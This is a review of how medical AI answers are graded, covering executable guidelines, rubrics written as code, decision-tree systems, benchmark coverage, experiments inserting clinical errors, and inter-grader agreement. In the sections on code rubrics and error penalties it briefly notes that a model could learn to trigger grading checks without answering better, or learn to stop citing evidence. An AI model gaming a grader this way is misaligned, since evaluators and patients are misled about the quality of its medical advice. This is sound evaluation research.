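Researchers in medical informatics have written executable guidelines for decades. A computer-interpretable guideline represents the knowledge a computer needs to advise clinicians in line with a guideline, according to *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*. *Evolution of the Arden Syntax* (Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues, 2018) traces Arden Syntax, one of the oldest languages for writing them, to a 1989 meeting of experts from universities, government and industry. HL7, the standards body that now maintains the language, explains in its guide *Arden Syntax* that each program, or medical logic module, holds enough knowledge for a single decision. Its data section fetches values from the hospital's database, its logic section tests them, and its action section typically sends the clinician a message. A module for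 the urinary example could run whenever a doctor orders nitrofurantoin, fetch the latest eGFR and warn the doctor if it is below 45.

Other languages link many decisions and actions into a plan carried out over time. One is GLIF. Its third version, *GLIF3*, encodes a guideline at three levels, from a readable flowchart to a specification that a particular hospital can run.

Getting the data was a persistent difficulty. Hospitals stored their data differently, so Arden modules kept the local database queries inside curly braces, and each new hospital had to rewrite them. Informaticians called this the "curly braces problem". *Executing medical logic modules expressed in ArdenML using Drools* (2012) lists it, along with Arden's complex syntax and the lack of a generally available compiler, among the reasons the language had not spread widely after nearly two decades. Jenders and colleagues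 are more positive and point to several commercial vendors that adopted it. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* describes a later tool that generates the database queries for GLIF3 automatically.

The founders of Arden Syntax wanted clinicians to write and check its modules themselves. Hospitals instead gave the job to programmers, who asked for loops, objects and other ordinary programming features. Jenders and colleagues concede that these additions made the language more powerful but may have made the modules harder for clinicians to check. Rubrics written as code will probably run into the same conflict.

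Some of these systems come close to grading. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* applies an executable guideline to care patients have already received. The software in *Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations* converts each recommendation into a rule with an event, a condition and an action, and runs it on a hospital's coded data.

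In a patient record, the eGFR is a number in a field and the prescription has a drug code, so a program can check directly whether nitrofurantoin was prescribed. A model's written answer may name the drug to recommend it, reject it, compare it with another or attach a condition to its use. Before it can apply any rule, a grading program has to work out which of these is meant from wording that differs in every answer.

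In *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM*, Schubert, Soyka and colleagues (2025) had language models apply guideline-based checklists directly to written medical reports, so no one had to code the reports first. In small tests, GPT-4 judged 67 of 77 checklist items correctly on simulated headache reports, and the system judged 24 of 31 correctly on physicians' reports about four other neurological conditions.

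### Rubrics translated into Python

In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models write programs that grade free text. A model translates each criterion into a Python function once, and ordinary code then scores every answer. Each function takes the question and the answer, adds or subtracts points for features it finds, and returns a score. They tried three versions: plain Python, Python with two text-processing libraries (NLTK and spaCy), and Python with a larger set of tools, including detectors for negation, clinical terms and quantities.

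Code can also branch, which a flat list of weighted criteria can't. *ExecRubrics* gives the example of a patient with a penicillin allergy, which would activate a branch that rewards alternatives to penicillin and penalizes an answer that recommends amoxicillin without a caveat. Such a branch needs a good list of drugs. A program that looked for names ending in "-cillin" would miss pivmecillinam, a penicillin that is one of NICE's second choices for a urinary infection.

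The published code is cruder than this example. In the program that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for HealthBench, a question about an allergy triggers a search of the answer for any of five strings, including "avoid" and "allerg", and finding one earns 4 points. An answer that told the patient "your allergy is no reason to refuse amoxicillin" would earn those points. Another check looks for contradictions by searching for pairs of opposites, such as "recommended" and "not recommended", but any text that contains "not recommended" also contains "recommended". On a plain reading of the code, an answer warning that nitrofurantoin "is not recommended at this eGFR and should not be used" would count as contradicting itself twice and score −1 on this check instead of +3.

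To test the programs, Dhole and colleagues measured how often each program gave the better of two answers the higher score. For HealthBench, they used 255 pairs. In each pair, a physician's answer counted as the better one, and the other came from a model that had received a rubric for a different question. The criteria were HealthBench's five axes, such as accuracy and completeness, each defined in a sentence, rather than the physicians' criteria for each conversation. No program therefore had to check anything as specific as a dose. The table shows the share of pairs that each program ranked correctly.

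| Model that wrote the program | Python alone | With NLTK and spaCy | With the larger set of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

A small language model, Qwen3-30B, scored 0.52 when it applied the same five axes in plain language. GPT-5.5 scored 0.64 when it chose the better answer without a rubric. The best program therefore beat the plain-language rubric by two or three pairs out of 255, and neither is clearly better than chance. This result can't show that code grades medical answers as well as a language model does. Treating physicians' answers as the better ones may have contributed to the low scores, because physicians tend to write briefly and Claude's completeness function gives full marks for substance only to answers of at least 80 words, unless the question asks for a short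 one.

The programs did better on two collections without a medical focus, reaching 0.75 against 0.62 for plain-language criteria on HelpSteer, a set of general model answers, and 0.91 against 0.76 on ArgQuality, a set of short arguments. The ArgQuality lead depends on a weak baseline, though, because the smaller Qwen3-14B reached 0.90 when it rated the arguments from 1 to 10 instead of giving yes/no verdicts. The programs' clearest advantage is speed, since Gemini's plain programs took about 0.009 seconds per comparison on average, against 1.7 seconds for the Qwen grader.

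### Decision trees and formal rules

CPGPrompt and VerClin also execute guidelines, but on a description of the patient, and neither was built mainly as a grader. In *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a language model converts a guideline into a decision tree. Each node names a feature, such as a sudden severe "thunderclap" headache, and gives an action to take if the patient has it and a node to go to next if not. Some nodes require a minimum number of features, such as two out of three. People checked every tree and found that the model sometimes miscounted the required number or handled time limits imprecisely.

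GPT-4o then works through the tree for an invented patient, answering yes or no at each node until it reaches an action. Deng and colleagues tested this on 323 cases of headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer. The system never missed a patient who needed a referral, but all 99 back pain cases and 91 of the 96 prostate cases called for one, which makes the result less impressive. The reported precision implies that the system also referred more than 20 of the 30 headache patients who didn't need a referral.

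Choosing the exact pathway was harder. The F1 score, which combines the share of chosen pathways that were correct with the share of correct pathways that were chosen, was 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.44 for headache. For headache patients who met none of the guideline's conditions, it fell to 0.06. The model tended to refer these patients even though their notes contained phrases such as "denies neurological deficits". Prostate cases depended mostly on laboratory thresholds, which left less to interpret. In back pain cases, the model sometimes confused categories that the guideline separates, such as a first episode and pain that had not improved after one to six weeks.

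So a language model following a decision tree can also misread a negation, although GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do better. The tree can make such an error more serious because its urgent questions come first, and one mistaken yes ends the process with a referral. A grader's tree would have the same weakness if an early question decided the verdict.

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a system that uses formal logic. A language model turns each guideline into triggers (the conditions under which it applies) and exclusions. Another step turns the patient's conversation into separate claims, recording whom each concerns, when it held and whether the speaker asserted or denied it. An ordinary program then compares the claims with the guideline and marks every condition as entailed,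 contradicted, both or unknown.

"Unknown" is useful in the urinary example because the doctor doesn't mention pregnancy. Two encodings of the same sentence can then lead to different advice. If the rule has "not pregnant" among its triggers, the advice for non-pregnant women stays unresolved. If it has "pregnant" as an exclusion instead, the advice applies, because in VerClin an unknown exclusion doesn't cancel a trigger that holds.

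When an unknown condition could change the result, VerClin has a language model judge it from the evidence in the conversation. Other model calls, acting as specialists, screen the matching guidelines, and GPT-5.2 is given the accepted guidance and writes the answer. VerClin's logic constrains the guidance that GPT-5.2 receives, but no step checks whether the answer follows it, as a grader would have to.

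VerClin scored 74.4 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 69.9 for GPT-5.2 with five retrieved pieces of guidance and 46.9 for GPT-5.2 alone with high reasoning effort. These scores are weak evidence about real guidelines because Fan and colleagues extracted their "guidelines" from HealthBench rubrics and corrected the rules using failures on the benchmarks they were testing. They describe the results as fitted performance. A test that removed the language model's judgments on unknown conditions is more informative. The score dropped by 8.65 points because many matching guidelines stayed unresolved.

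### Repeatability and meaning

A program gives the same answer the same grade every time, and anyone can inspect the line of code that produced it. Language models are less repeatable. Deng and colleagues ran their cases five times with little randomness, and the F1 scores for pathways still had standard deviations of up to 0.04. Replacing the grader can also shift scores, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo on HealthBench. But a program that misreads "provided her eGFR is at least 45" will misread it in every answer that uses the phrase. Dhole and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to trigger such checks without answering better.

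Guideline rubrics can avoid much of this trade-off. Writing the limit of 45 into the criterion makes verdicts more consistent without reducing the grader's ability to understand the answer. That ability is lost when a list of words replaces the grader. For most recommendations, a yes/no item or a short tree with explicit thresholds therefore seems better than a program that processes the text directly.

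Code could still do the part that needs no reading. A language model would fill in a short form for each drug in the answer, giving its name and dose, whether the answer recommends or rejects it, and any condition attached. A program would then apply the rubric to the form. VerClin does something similar with patient conversations, and Dhole and colleagues propose, as future work, extracting claims before scoring. The reading would still take the most computation. Fan and colleagues abandoned one rerun of VerClin on 1,000 cases because it would have needed roughly 36,000 more judgments from a language model. But a reviewer could see whether a wrong verdict came from the form or the rule. For the Macrobid answer, the form should contain "nitrofurantoin, recommended, no condition", and the program would compare that with the patient's eGFR of 38 and subtract the 8 points.

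## Coverage: what the criteria check and what they miss

A rubric score reflects only what the criteria check. People use "coverage" to mean three different things. Guideline coverage is the share of relevant recommendations that a benchmark tests. Answer coverage is the share of good advice that a criterion rewards. Error coverage is the share of possible mistakes that would lower the score.

The urinary infection rubric shows how much these kinds of coverage can differ. Its guideline coverage is good, at least for women who are not pregnant, because it tests nearly everything that NICE recommends for them. Its answer coverage is weaker, because no criterion covers how bad the woman's symptoms are or what she would prefer. Its error coverage is poor. Suppose an answer for the woman with an eGFR of 38 checks for pregnancy, recommends trimethoprim at the right dose, suggests ibuprofen and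 plenty of fluids, and tells her to come back if she is no better in two weeks. It would probably earn all 22 points. But ibuprofen can further damage weak kidneys, and she should seek help if she hasn't started to improve within 48 hours of taking the antibiotic. The rubric misses both mistakes because its criteria don't specify which painkiller to suggest or how soon she should seek further help.

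### Which guidelines the questions come from

CPGBench has the widest guideline coverage of the benchmarks described so far. Earlier tests used small selections. Tan and colleagues list one with 135 questions about 20 cases and another with 70 questions about NICE guidance.

About 88% of CPGBench's 32,155 recommendations come from five countries: Canada (22.3%), the United Kingdom (21.7%), Germany (19.2%), the United States (13.3%) and Australia (11.9%). Another 1.8% come from Japan, and none come from countries in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The World Health Organization's guidelines fill some of the gap, but 45% of its recommendations in the set concern preventive medicine. The collection stops in August 2025. The yearly number of recommendations falls after 2022, which Tan and colleagues suggest may reflect disruption to guideline writing during the pandemic.

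The set covers all 24 specialties recognised by the American Board of Medical Specialties. Paediatrics (19.4%), internal medicine (13.5%) and preventive medicine (10.1%) make up about 43% of it. Emergency medicine has 1.8%, or roughly 580 recommendations, while plastic surgery and nuclear medicine have about 100 each. These shares are approximate, because GPT-4o assigned the specialties, nobody checked its labels, and many recommendations could belong to several specialties. Even so, an average over the whole set depends much more on advice about children than on advice about eye disease (1.1%).

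The average also gives every recommendation equal weight. An automatic filter marked 6,632 of them, about a fifth, as safety-critical, meaning that an omission, delay or mistake could cause severe harm or death within hours to days. The other four-fifths therefore mostly determine the overall result. CPGBench has the widest guideline coverage, but it checks almost none of each answer because each conversation tests a single recommendation. A reply can contain the target recommendation along with several dangerous ones and still score 1.

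### Regional differences and recent updates

Guidelines differ between countries, and a benchmark based on one country's guidance can't test whether a model gives the right answer for each country. To test this, Bergamaschi and colleagues used 82 BMJ Best Practice topics that have both a US and an international edition. They wrote 731 cases about points where the editions disagree, such as a diagnostic threshold or a first-line drug, each with a US and an international version. They also have a separate test set of 630 cases on recently changed US advice.

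Seven Gemini models, all from Google's smaller Flash and Flash Lite lines, answered these cases under four conditions: without help, after one round of web search, with the right edition of the article in the prompt, and with the wrong or superseded edition. The table shows the average share of answers that received the top grade. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the differences that Bergamaschi and colleagues report.

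| | US version | International version | Recent updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | about 69% | about 58% | 70.9% |
| Change with web search | −0.4 points | +4.2 points | +4.6 points |
| With the right edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | about 86% |

The models did worse on the international versions, and web search closed only part of the gap. Some answers used local terms, such as 999 or Hartmann's solution (an intravenous fluid), but applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem in China, where some low-scoring answers did not fit local guidelines, regulations or access to care.

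These results also show that guideline coverage can affect whether web search seems worth using. On the main benchmark, which comes entirely from US editions, search raised adherence by only 0.8 points on average. It helped several times as much for users outside the United States, or for doctors asking about a recently revised treatment. A developer who looked only at the main benchmark might decide that search wasn't worth the trouble.

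Letting models search worked less well than giving them the right article, because a single round of queries could miss a recent revision or bring up older and American sources. With the wrong edition, every model scored lower than it did unaided. A model that faithfully follows retrieved guidance therefore needs a way to tell whether that guidance is current and local. Both editions come from one publisher and mainly reflect wealthy health systems, so the test can't show how models handle cases in places with fewer diagnostic tests and drugs. Bergamaschi and colleagues also had not checked their automated grader against doctors on these cases, so gains of four or five points are somewhat uncertain.

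### Outdated criteria

In the update cases, models without guidance often gave outdated advice and lost credit because the reference plans were current. If the plans had come from the old edition, a model that had found the new advice would have lost credit instead. An outdated criterion is therefore worse than a missing one, because it can reverse the ranking of two answers.

Kaul and Khurshid describe an AI answer that followed guidelines from 2018, which rely on a widely available proxy measure. The answer therefore did not use the more precise laboratory results the AI had been given, or mention that newer guidelines might treat those results differently. It might well have earned full marks under a rubric based on the 2018 guidelines.

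Updating the criterion to match the new recommendation only partly solves the problem. An answer that repeats the old advice then gets no points, but neither does one that leaves the subject out, even though the old advice may be much more harmful. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) makes this distinction in its questions, which have one option that matches the current guideline, one that matches the outdated guideline, two that match neither, and "I do not know". A rubric could do the same by adding a penalty for the outdated advice.

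Finding out why a model gave the old advice can also help. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) gives models the clinical topic alone, the topic with the earlier recommendation, or both of these with evidence from the updated guideline. The grader always compares the answer with the updated recommendation. A model that fails only without the new evidence probably doesn't know about the change, while one that fails even with the evidence has trouble using it.

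Graders may miss outdated advice if the criterion is vague. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of cancer guidelines, warns that models can support old recommendations with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. A grader checking whether an answer "cites appropriate evidence" could easily accept this outdated support.

### Questions that no guideline settles

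Most guidelines cover one disease. Suppose the woman with the urinary infection also takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. Trimethoprim and methotrexate both interfere with folate, and together they can stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells. An answer that recommended trimethoprim would still earn the 8 points for the antibiotic, because the rubric comes from a guideline about urinary infections and has no criterion about her arthritis drug.

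Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that doctors often have to depart from the standard pathway for patients with several conditions, particularly older patients, because the treatments compete. Kaul and Khurshid add that guidelines don't usually offer alternatives for patients who don't follow the recommended treatment. They also give an example of a prescribing cascade, in which doctors prescribe one drug to treat the side effects of another. OpenEvidence's guideline-based answer missed the cascade and recommended increasing the patient's dose of furosemide, a diuretic, when it should have recommended reducing it.

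When no guideline covers a rare disease or an unusual group of patients, developers can leave the questions out, base the criteria on consensus statements, or ask physicians to write them from experience. Leaving the questions out probably inflates models' scores, because these may be the questions that models answer worst. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* points out that training data may contain few updates for under-represented cancers, languages and regions, which makes it harder for models to correct outdated knowledge.

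A criterion can still be useful when nobody knows the right treatment. It could give credit for asking what other medicines the patient takes, for saying that the guideline doesn't cover this combination, or for referring the patient to a specialist. These criteria reward careful behaviour, but a physician has to judge what counts as careful, so the rubric is no longer based on the guideline alone.

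### Parts of a good answer without a criterion

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examines medical benchmarks for "missing criteria", which it defines as checkable requirements that the question implies but the rubric omits. These faults are hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of what a good answer should include. The usual substitute is to compare one rubric with another.

*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) compared automatically written rubrics with physicians' rubrics for 254 HealthBench conversations. The researchers split the physicians' criteria into single requirements and had a language model judge whether each automatic rubric included them. A general rubric, with the same criteria for every question, included 4.2% of the requirements. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote directly from the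 question included 40.8%. Rubrics from the researchers' system, which searches medical websites, extracts facts and audits its draft for gaps, included 50.2%.

So even the best of these rubrics left out about half of what physicians had asked for, and only 29% of its requirements appeared in the physicians' rubrics. Some of the other requirements are presumably irrelevant, but others may be sound points the physicians forgot. The comparison can't separate the two because it treats the physicians' rubrics as complete.

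Coverage depended more on identifying the user's needs than on extracting medical facts. When Chen and colleagues removed the step that works out what the user needs, such as missing history or a suitable style of explanation, the share captured on a subset of HealthBench fell by 14.6 points. It fell by only 0.4 points when they removed the step that breaks the evidence into facts. This suggests a weakness in rubrics drawn only from guidelines, because a guideline contains facts about treatment but can't include the particulars of how a given user asked the question.

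### One error in an otherwise unchanged answer

A rubric can list everything a good answer needs and still fail to penalize a dangerous sentence added to the answer. In *When Rubrics Fail* (September 2026), Farrow, Li and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how often this happens. They took answers written by OpenAI's o3, inserted one clinical error into each, left the rest unchanged, and checked whether the score fell.

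Farrow and colleagues used 500 conversations from HealthBench, the 525 cases of HealthBench Professional and 585 English cases from LiveMedBench, a benchmark of clinical cases gathered online. They drew up a list of 13 types of error from earlier studies of medical language models and revised it with clinicians. For each answer, two models had to agree that a type of error could apply. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then edited the answer to add that error. A program checked that the edit was small, and another model checked that it contained the intended error, could affect diagnosis or management, and didn't stand out. They discarded edits that failed twice. This produced 6,344 pairs of original and edited answers, which they scored with each benchmark's own rubrics and usual grader.

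Five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, including some with edits by two other models. Two reviewers judged each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they thought the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one pair, for example, the edit replaced paracetamol or ibuprofen with aspirin for a child with an ear infection, which risks Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. Most of the disagreement involved invented evidence, overconfidence, extra diagnoses and needless urgency, which don't always change what the patient does next. Without those four types, agreement rose to 84%.

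The main result is the probability that the rubric ranks the original answer above the altered one, with ties counted as half:

$$P = \frac{\text{pairs where the original scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect rubric would get 1, and one that ranked each pair at random or scored every pair as a tie would get 0.5.

| | Original scores higher | Tie | Altered answer scores higher | Probability |
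|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks. On HealthBench Professional, the error lowered the score in only about one pair in 14, as expected for rubrics with about two criteria each. The altered answer sometimes scored higher, probably because the grader can judge an unrelated criterion differently when grading a nearly identical answer.

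The averages hide large differences between types of error. The next table gives the HealthBench results by type. The second column shows how often the clinicians thought the error could change diagnosis or management, based on only nine pairs per type. The last column shows how often the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content, according to a majority vote of three language models.

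| Error | Clinicians: could change care | Original scores higher | Probability | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 100% | 72.8% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 56.7% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Too much urgency | 72% | 46.6% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omitted step or safeguard | 94% | 33.6% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 0.593 | 41% |
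| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 20.3% | 0.552 | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 17.8% | 0.541 | 79% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 19.0% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 0.516 | 95% |
| Failure to ask for information (6 pairs) | 56% | 0% | 0.335 | 33% |

Wrong doses and thresholds are the most worrying errors in the table. Every reviewer thought they could change the patient's care, yet the rubrics ranked the original answer higher in fewer than a fifth of pairs. The last column largely explains why. A physician who reads about chest pain knows that the answer must send the patient to hospital and writes a criterion for it, but can't easily predict which of the many numbers in a long answer will be wrong.

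The choice of grader doesn't explain the result. Farrow and colleagues regraded a similar set of HealthBench pairs with two newer models, and ties were still the most common outcome, with probabilities of 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.619 for GLM 5.2. Rubrics detected errors most often in answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, a weak medical model, and least often in answers by o3, the strongest of the three models that wrote answers. Answer length explained perhaps two-fifths of this gap, since errors were harder to detect in longer answers. If the pattern holds for current models, HealthBench may be least sensitive to errors in answers from the models that score best on it.

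The experiment used artificial errors, and nobody checked the original answers for mistakes. It also measures whether an error would show up in the score, not how often models make errors. A model with a high HealthBench score may rarely get a dose wrong, but the score isn't evidence that its doses are right.

### Specific and general criteria

Farrow and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with MedHallu, a dataset that pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to each medical question. They scored 490 pairs with three kinds of rubric and three graders. The general rubric had the same 12 criteria for every question, such as "medically accurate". The OpenRubrics tool generated roughly eight broad criteria for each question. The RubricHub tool generated roughly 29, most of which named particular facts. The table gives the probability of ranking the correct answer higher.

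| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

With the general rubric, the result depends heavily on the grader, because the grader has to judge accuracy from its own medical knowledge, and GPT-4.1 has more medical knowledge than the small Qwen model. RubricHub puts the facts in the criteria, and the small model does almost as well as the large one. Writing the eGFR limit of 45 into the urinary penalty has the same advantage. However, the comparison favors RubricHub, which had access to the research abstract behind each question when generating its criteria.

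Tailoring a rubric to the question doesn't help if the criteria stay vague. GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the general rubric, possibly because the general rubric explicitly covers accuracy. Fact-checking criteria seem to matter most. When Farrow and colleagues removed them from RubricHub's rubrics, GPT-4.1's result on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

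HealthBench allows the same comparison because it has both question-specific criteria and shared consensus criteria. For wrong thresholds, question-specific criteria about the altered content scored 0.638, while the consensus criteria scored 0.501, no better than chance. For wrong doses, the scores were 0.616 and 0.511. The two kinds were almost equal for wrong treatments, at 0.677 and 0.667, and the consensus criteria scored slightly higher for needless urgency. A capable grader can often identify an unsuitable treatment without a specific criterion, but is less likely to detect that a cut-off should be 6.0 instead of 6.5.

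Specific criteria therefore detect only errors in the facts they name. General criteria apply to the whole answer but depend on the grader's own knowledge. In the urinary rubric, "recommends pain relief that is safe for this patient" would cover any painkiller but would need a grader that knows how ibuprofen affects the kidneys. "Recommends paracetamol and not ibuprofen" would work with almost any grader but would not cover an answer that suggested naproxen, a similar drug.

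### Two remedies and their false alarms

One possible remedy is to add a criterion for each known type of error. Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 types into 7-point penalties and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. It detected 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the needless urgency and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but only 30.8% of the wrong doses, 16.7% of the wrong thresholds and 2.2% of the omissions. Describing a type of error doesn't give the grader the facts it needs to recognise one.

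False alarms were rare for most of these criteria. GPT-4.1 found each problem in fewer than 2% of the original answers, except failure to ask for information, which it found in about 45%. The strong result for invented evidence was misleading. Farrow and colleagues replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 still called 29 of them fabricated, sometimes because it took the publication date to be in the future. It also called 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024 fabricated. The grader was apparently reacting to the presence of a cited study rather than checking whether the study existed. If this penalty were used as a training reward, it could teach a model to stop citing evidence.

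The other remedy is to check the answer's claims against outside sources. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. They left out errors of omission because these give no claim to check. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, turned each claim into a Google search and judged whether the results supported it. The system extracted the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it detected about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed in these pairs.

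But it also flagged the corresponding passage in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody verified these passages, so some may contain real mistakes by o3, but a flag rate that high makes the method hard to use. If one answer in ten contained an error of this kind and all the flags on original answers were false, the system would flag about 58 of every 100 answers, and only 8 of those would contain the error. A better collection of medical sources might reduce the false alarms. Farrow and colleagues considered a more thorough checker called MedScore, but it produced about 170 claims per answer, and checking them all would have exceeded their budget.

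### Whether more criteria would solve the problem

The rubrics may miss errors because they are too short. HealthBench's rubrics are longer than HealthBench Professional's and detected far more errors. Within HealthBench, conversations with more criteria also had fewer ties.

Having more criteria reduced ties but did not consistently improve rankings. Farrow and colleagues sorted the HealthBench conversations into five groups by number of criteria. The probability of ranking the original answer higher was 0.573 in the group with the fewest criteria, 0.638 in the middle group and 0.597 in the group with the most. Among pairs that weren't ties, the original scored higher 88% of the time with the fewest criteria and 68% with the most. Most of the extra criteria were unrelated to the error, so they broke ties almost at random.

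The extra criteria would have to concern the right things. Nobody can list every possible error in advance, but a criterion that states the correct value rules out many errors at once. For example, requiring "200 mg twice a day for 3 days" excludes every wrong dose of trimethoprim, and the 48-hour limit on waiting for improvement could be checked the same way. Guidelines state many of these numbers, so a rubric based on a guideline could detect more dose and threshold errors than most HealthBench rubrics do, at least for the main recommendations. A dose criterion would still need to list each acceptable alternative with its dose.

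Criteria that list what an answer should contain can't detect errors in what it adds, because an answer can meet every criterion and still include such errors. A response about a urinary infection might invent a study, suggest that the patient also has kidney stones, or give the wrong dose of a supplement that nobody asked about. A rubric writer could penalize the most likely errors of this kind, but the list would never be complete.

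The rubrics that Chen and colleagues generated show what better targeting can achieve, though they still failed to separate the two answers in most pairs. Each pair contained a good answer and a copy in which GPT-4.1 had made one clinical change, such as removing a warning sign or adding false reassurance. The original answer won in 38.2% of pairs, the other 61.8% were ties, and the altered answer never won. Counting each tie as half a win gives 0.69, compared with 0.599 for the physicians' rubrics in the Oxford experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues mostly describe changes to warnings, urgency and contraindications, which rubrics tend to detect more easily than wrong numbers.

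The only way to find errors that an answer adds is to check whether each claim in it is true and safe for the patient. Clinicians do this routinely when they read a colleague's advice. An automated grader that works through a fixed list of criteria makes this check only if one of the criteria requires it.

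## Agreement between graders

A well-chosen criterion can still give an unreliable score if graders interpret it differently. Suppose an answer about the urinary infection recommends "nitrofurantoin for three days, assuming she isn't pregnant and her kidneys are fine". One physician might accept this as meeting the criterion "Checks for pregnancy and kidney function", while another might want the answer to ask about both. Six of the 22 points would then depend on which physician graded the answer.

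Researchers usually measure whether two experts give the same verdict, or whether an automated grader matches the experts. They less often ask whether experts agree that a good answer should have to meet the criterion. Agreement on verdicts can't settle that question. If a guideline accepts either nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim but the criterion names only nitrofurantoin, two doctors and a language model would all mark an answer that recommends trimethoprim "not met".

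### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders match, can be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two graders who each marked a random 90% of criteria as met would agree 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

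Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. HealthBench reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases and marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians with that pass rate would agree by chance with probability 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646. The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, so kappa is about (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that every case had exactly two graders (94.1% did) and that both had the same pass rate.

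By a common convention, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and 0.36 as "fair". But low values are not unusual in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials in which psychiatrists diagnosing major depression reached a kappa of 0.28 despite using structured criteria.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the marks are the same. Tan and colleagues had two groups of clinicians rate whether the CPGBench conversations contained the intended recommendation. The groups gave the same mark 97% of the time, but kappa was −0.01. Almost every conversation got the top mark, so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. A kappa is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the frequency of each mark.

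Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The F1 score for a verdict is 2a / (2a + d), where a is the number of cases in which both sides gave that verdict and d is the number in which they disagreed. The validation of Med Evidence Bench includes 297 verdicts on whether an answer contained a critical error. Its published statistics imply that a majority of physicians found an error in 17 cases, and that the automated grader caught 14 of these and flagged 3 cases in which the majority found no error.

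$$F1_{\text{error}} = \frac{2 \times 14}{2 \times 14 + 6} = 0.82, \qquad F1_{\text{no error}} = \frac{2 \times 277}{2 \times 277 + 6} = 0.99$$

Macro-F1 is 0.91, while raw agreement is 98%. Macro-F1 is more informative here because it reflects how many of the rare errors the grader missed.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from one source, usually the thing being rated. A high value then means that ratings differ mainly because the answers differ, so the graders agree. For yes/no verdicts from two graders with the same pass rate, the intraclass correlation equals kappa, so it is also about 0.36 for HealthBench.

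### Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas used the 186 physicians' verdicts on HealthBench's consensus criteria to find out where disagreement comes from. The 60,896 verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation. These verdicts do not cover the much larger set of criteria written for individual conversations.

In a statistical model of the verdicts, differences in how hard the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8% of the variance, and differences in how lenient the physicians were accounted for 2.4%. Case-to-case variation accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

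The small share for physicians means that removing unusually strict or lenient ones would barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians they had identified as outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The small share doesn't mean that physicians agree, because two physicians could both pass 77% of cases but pass different ones.

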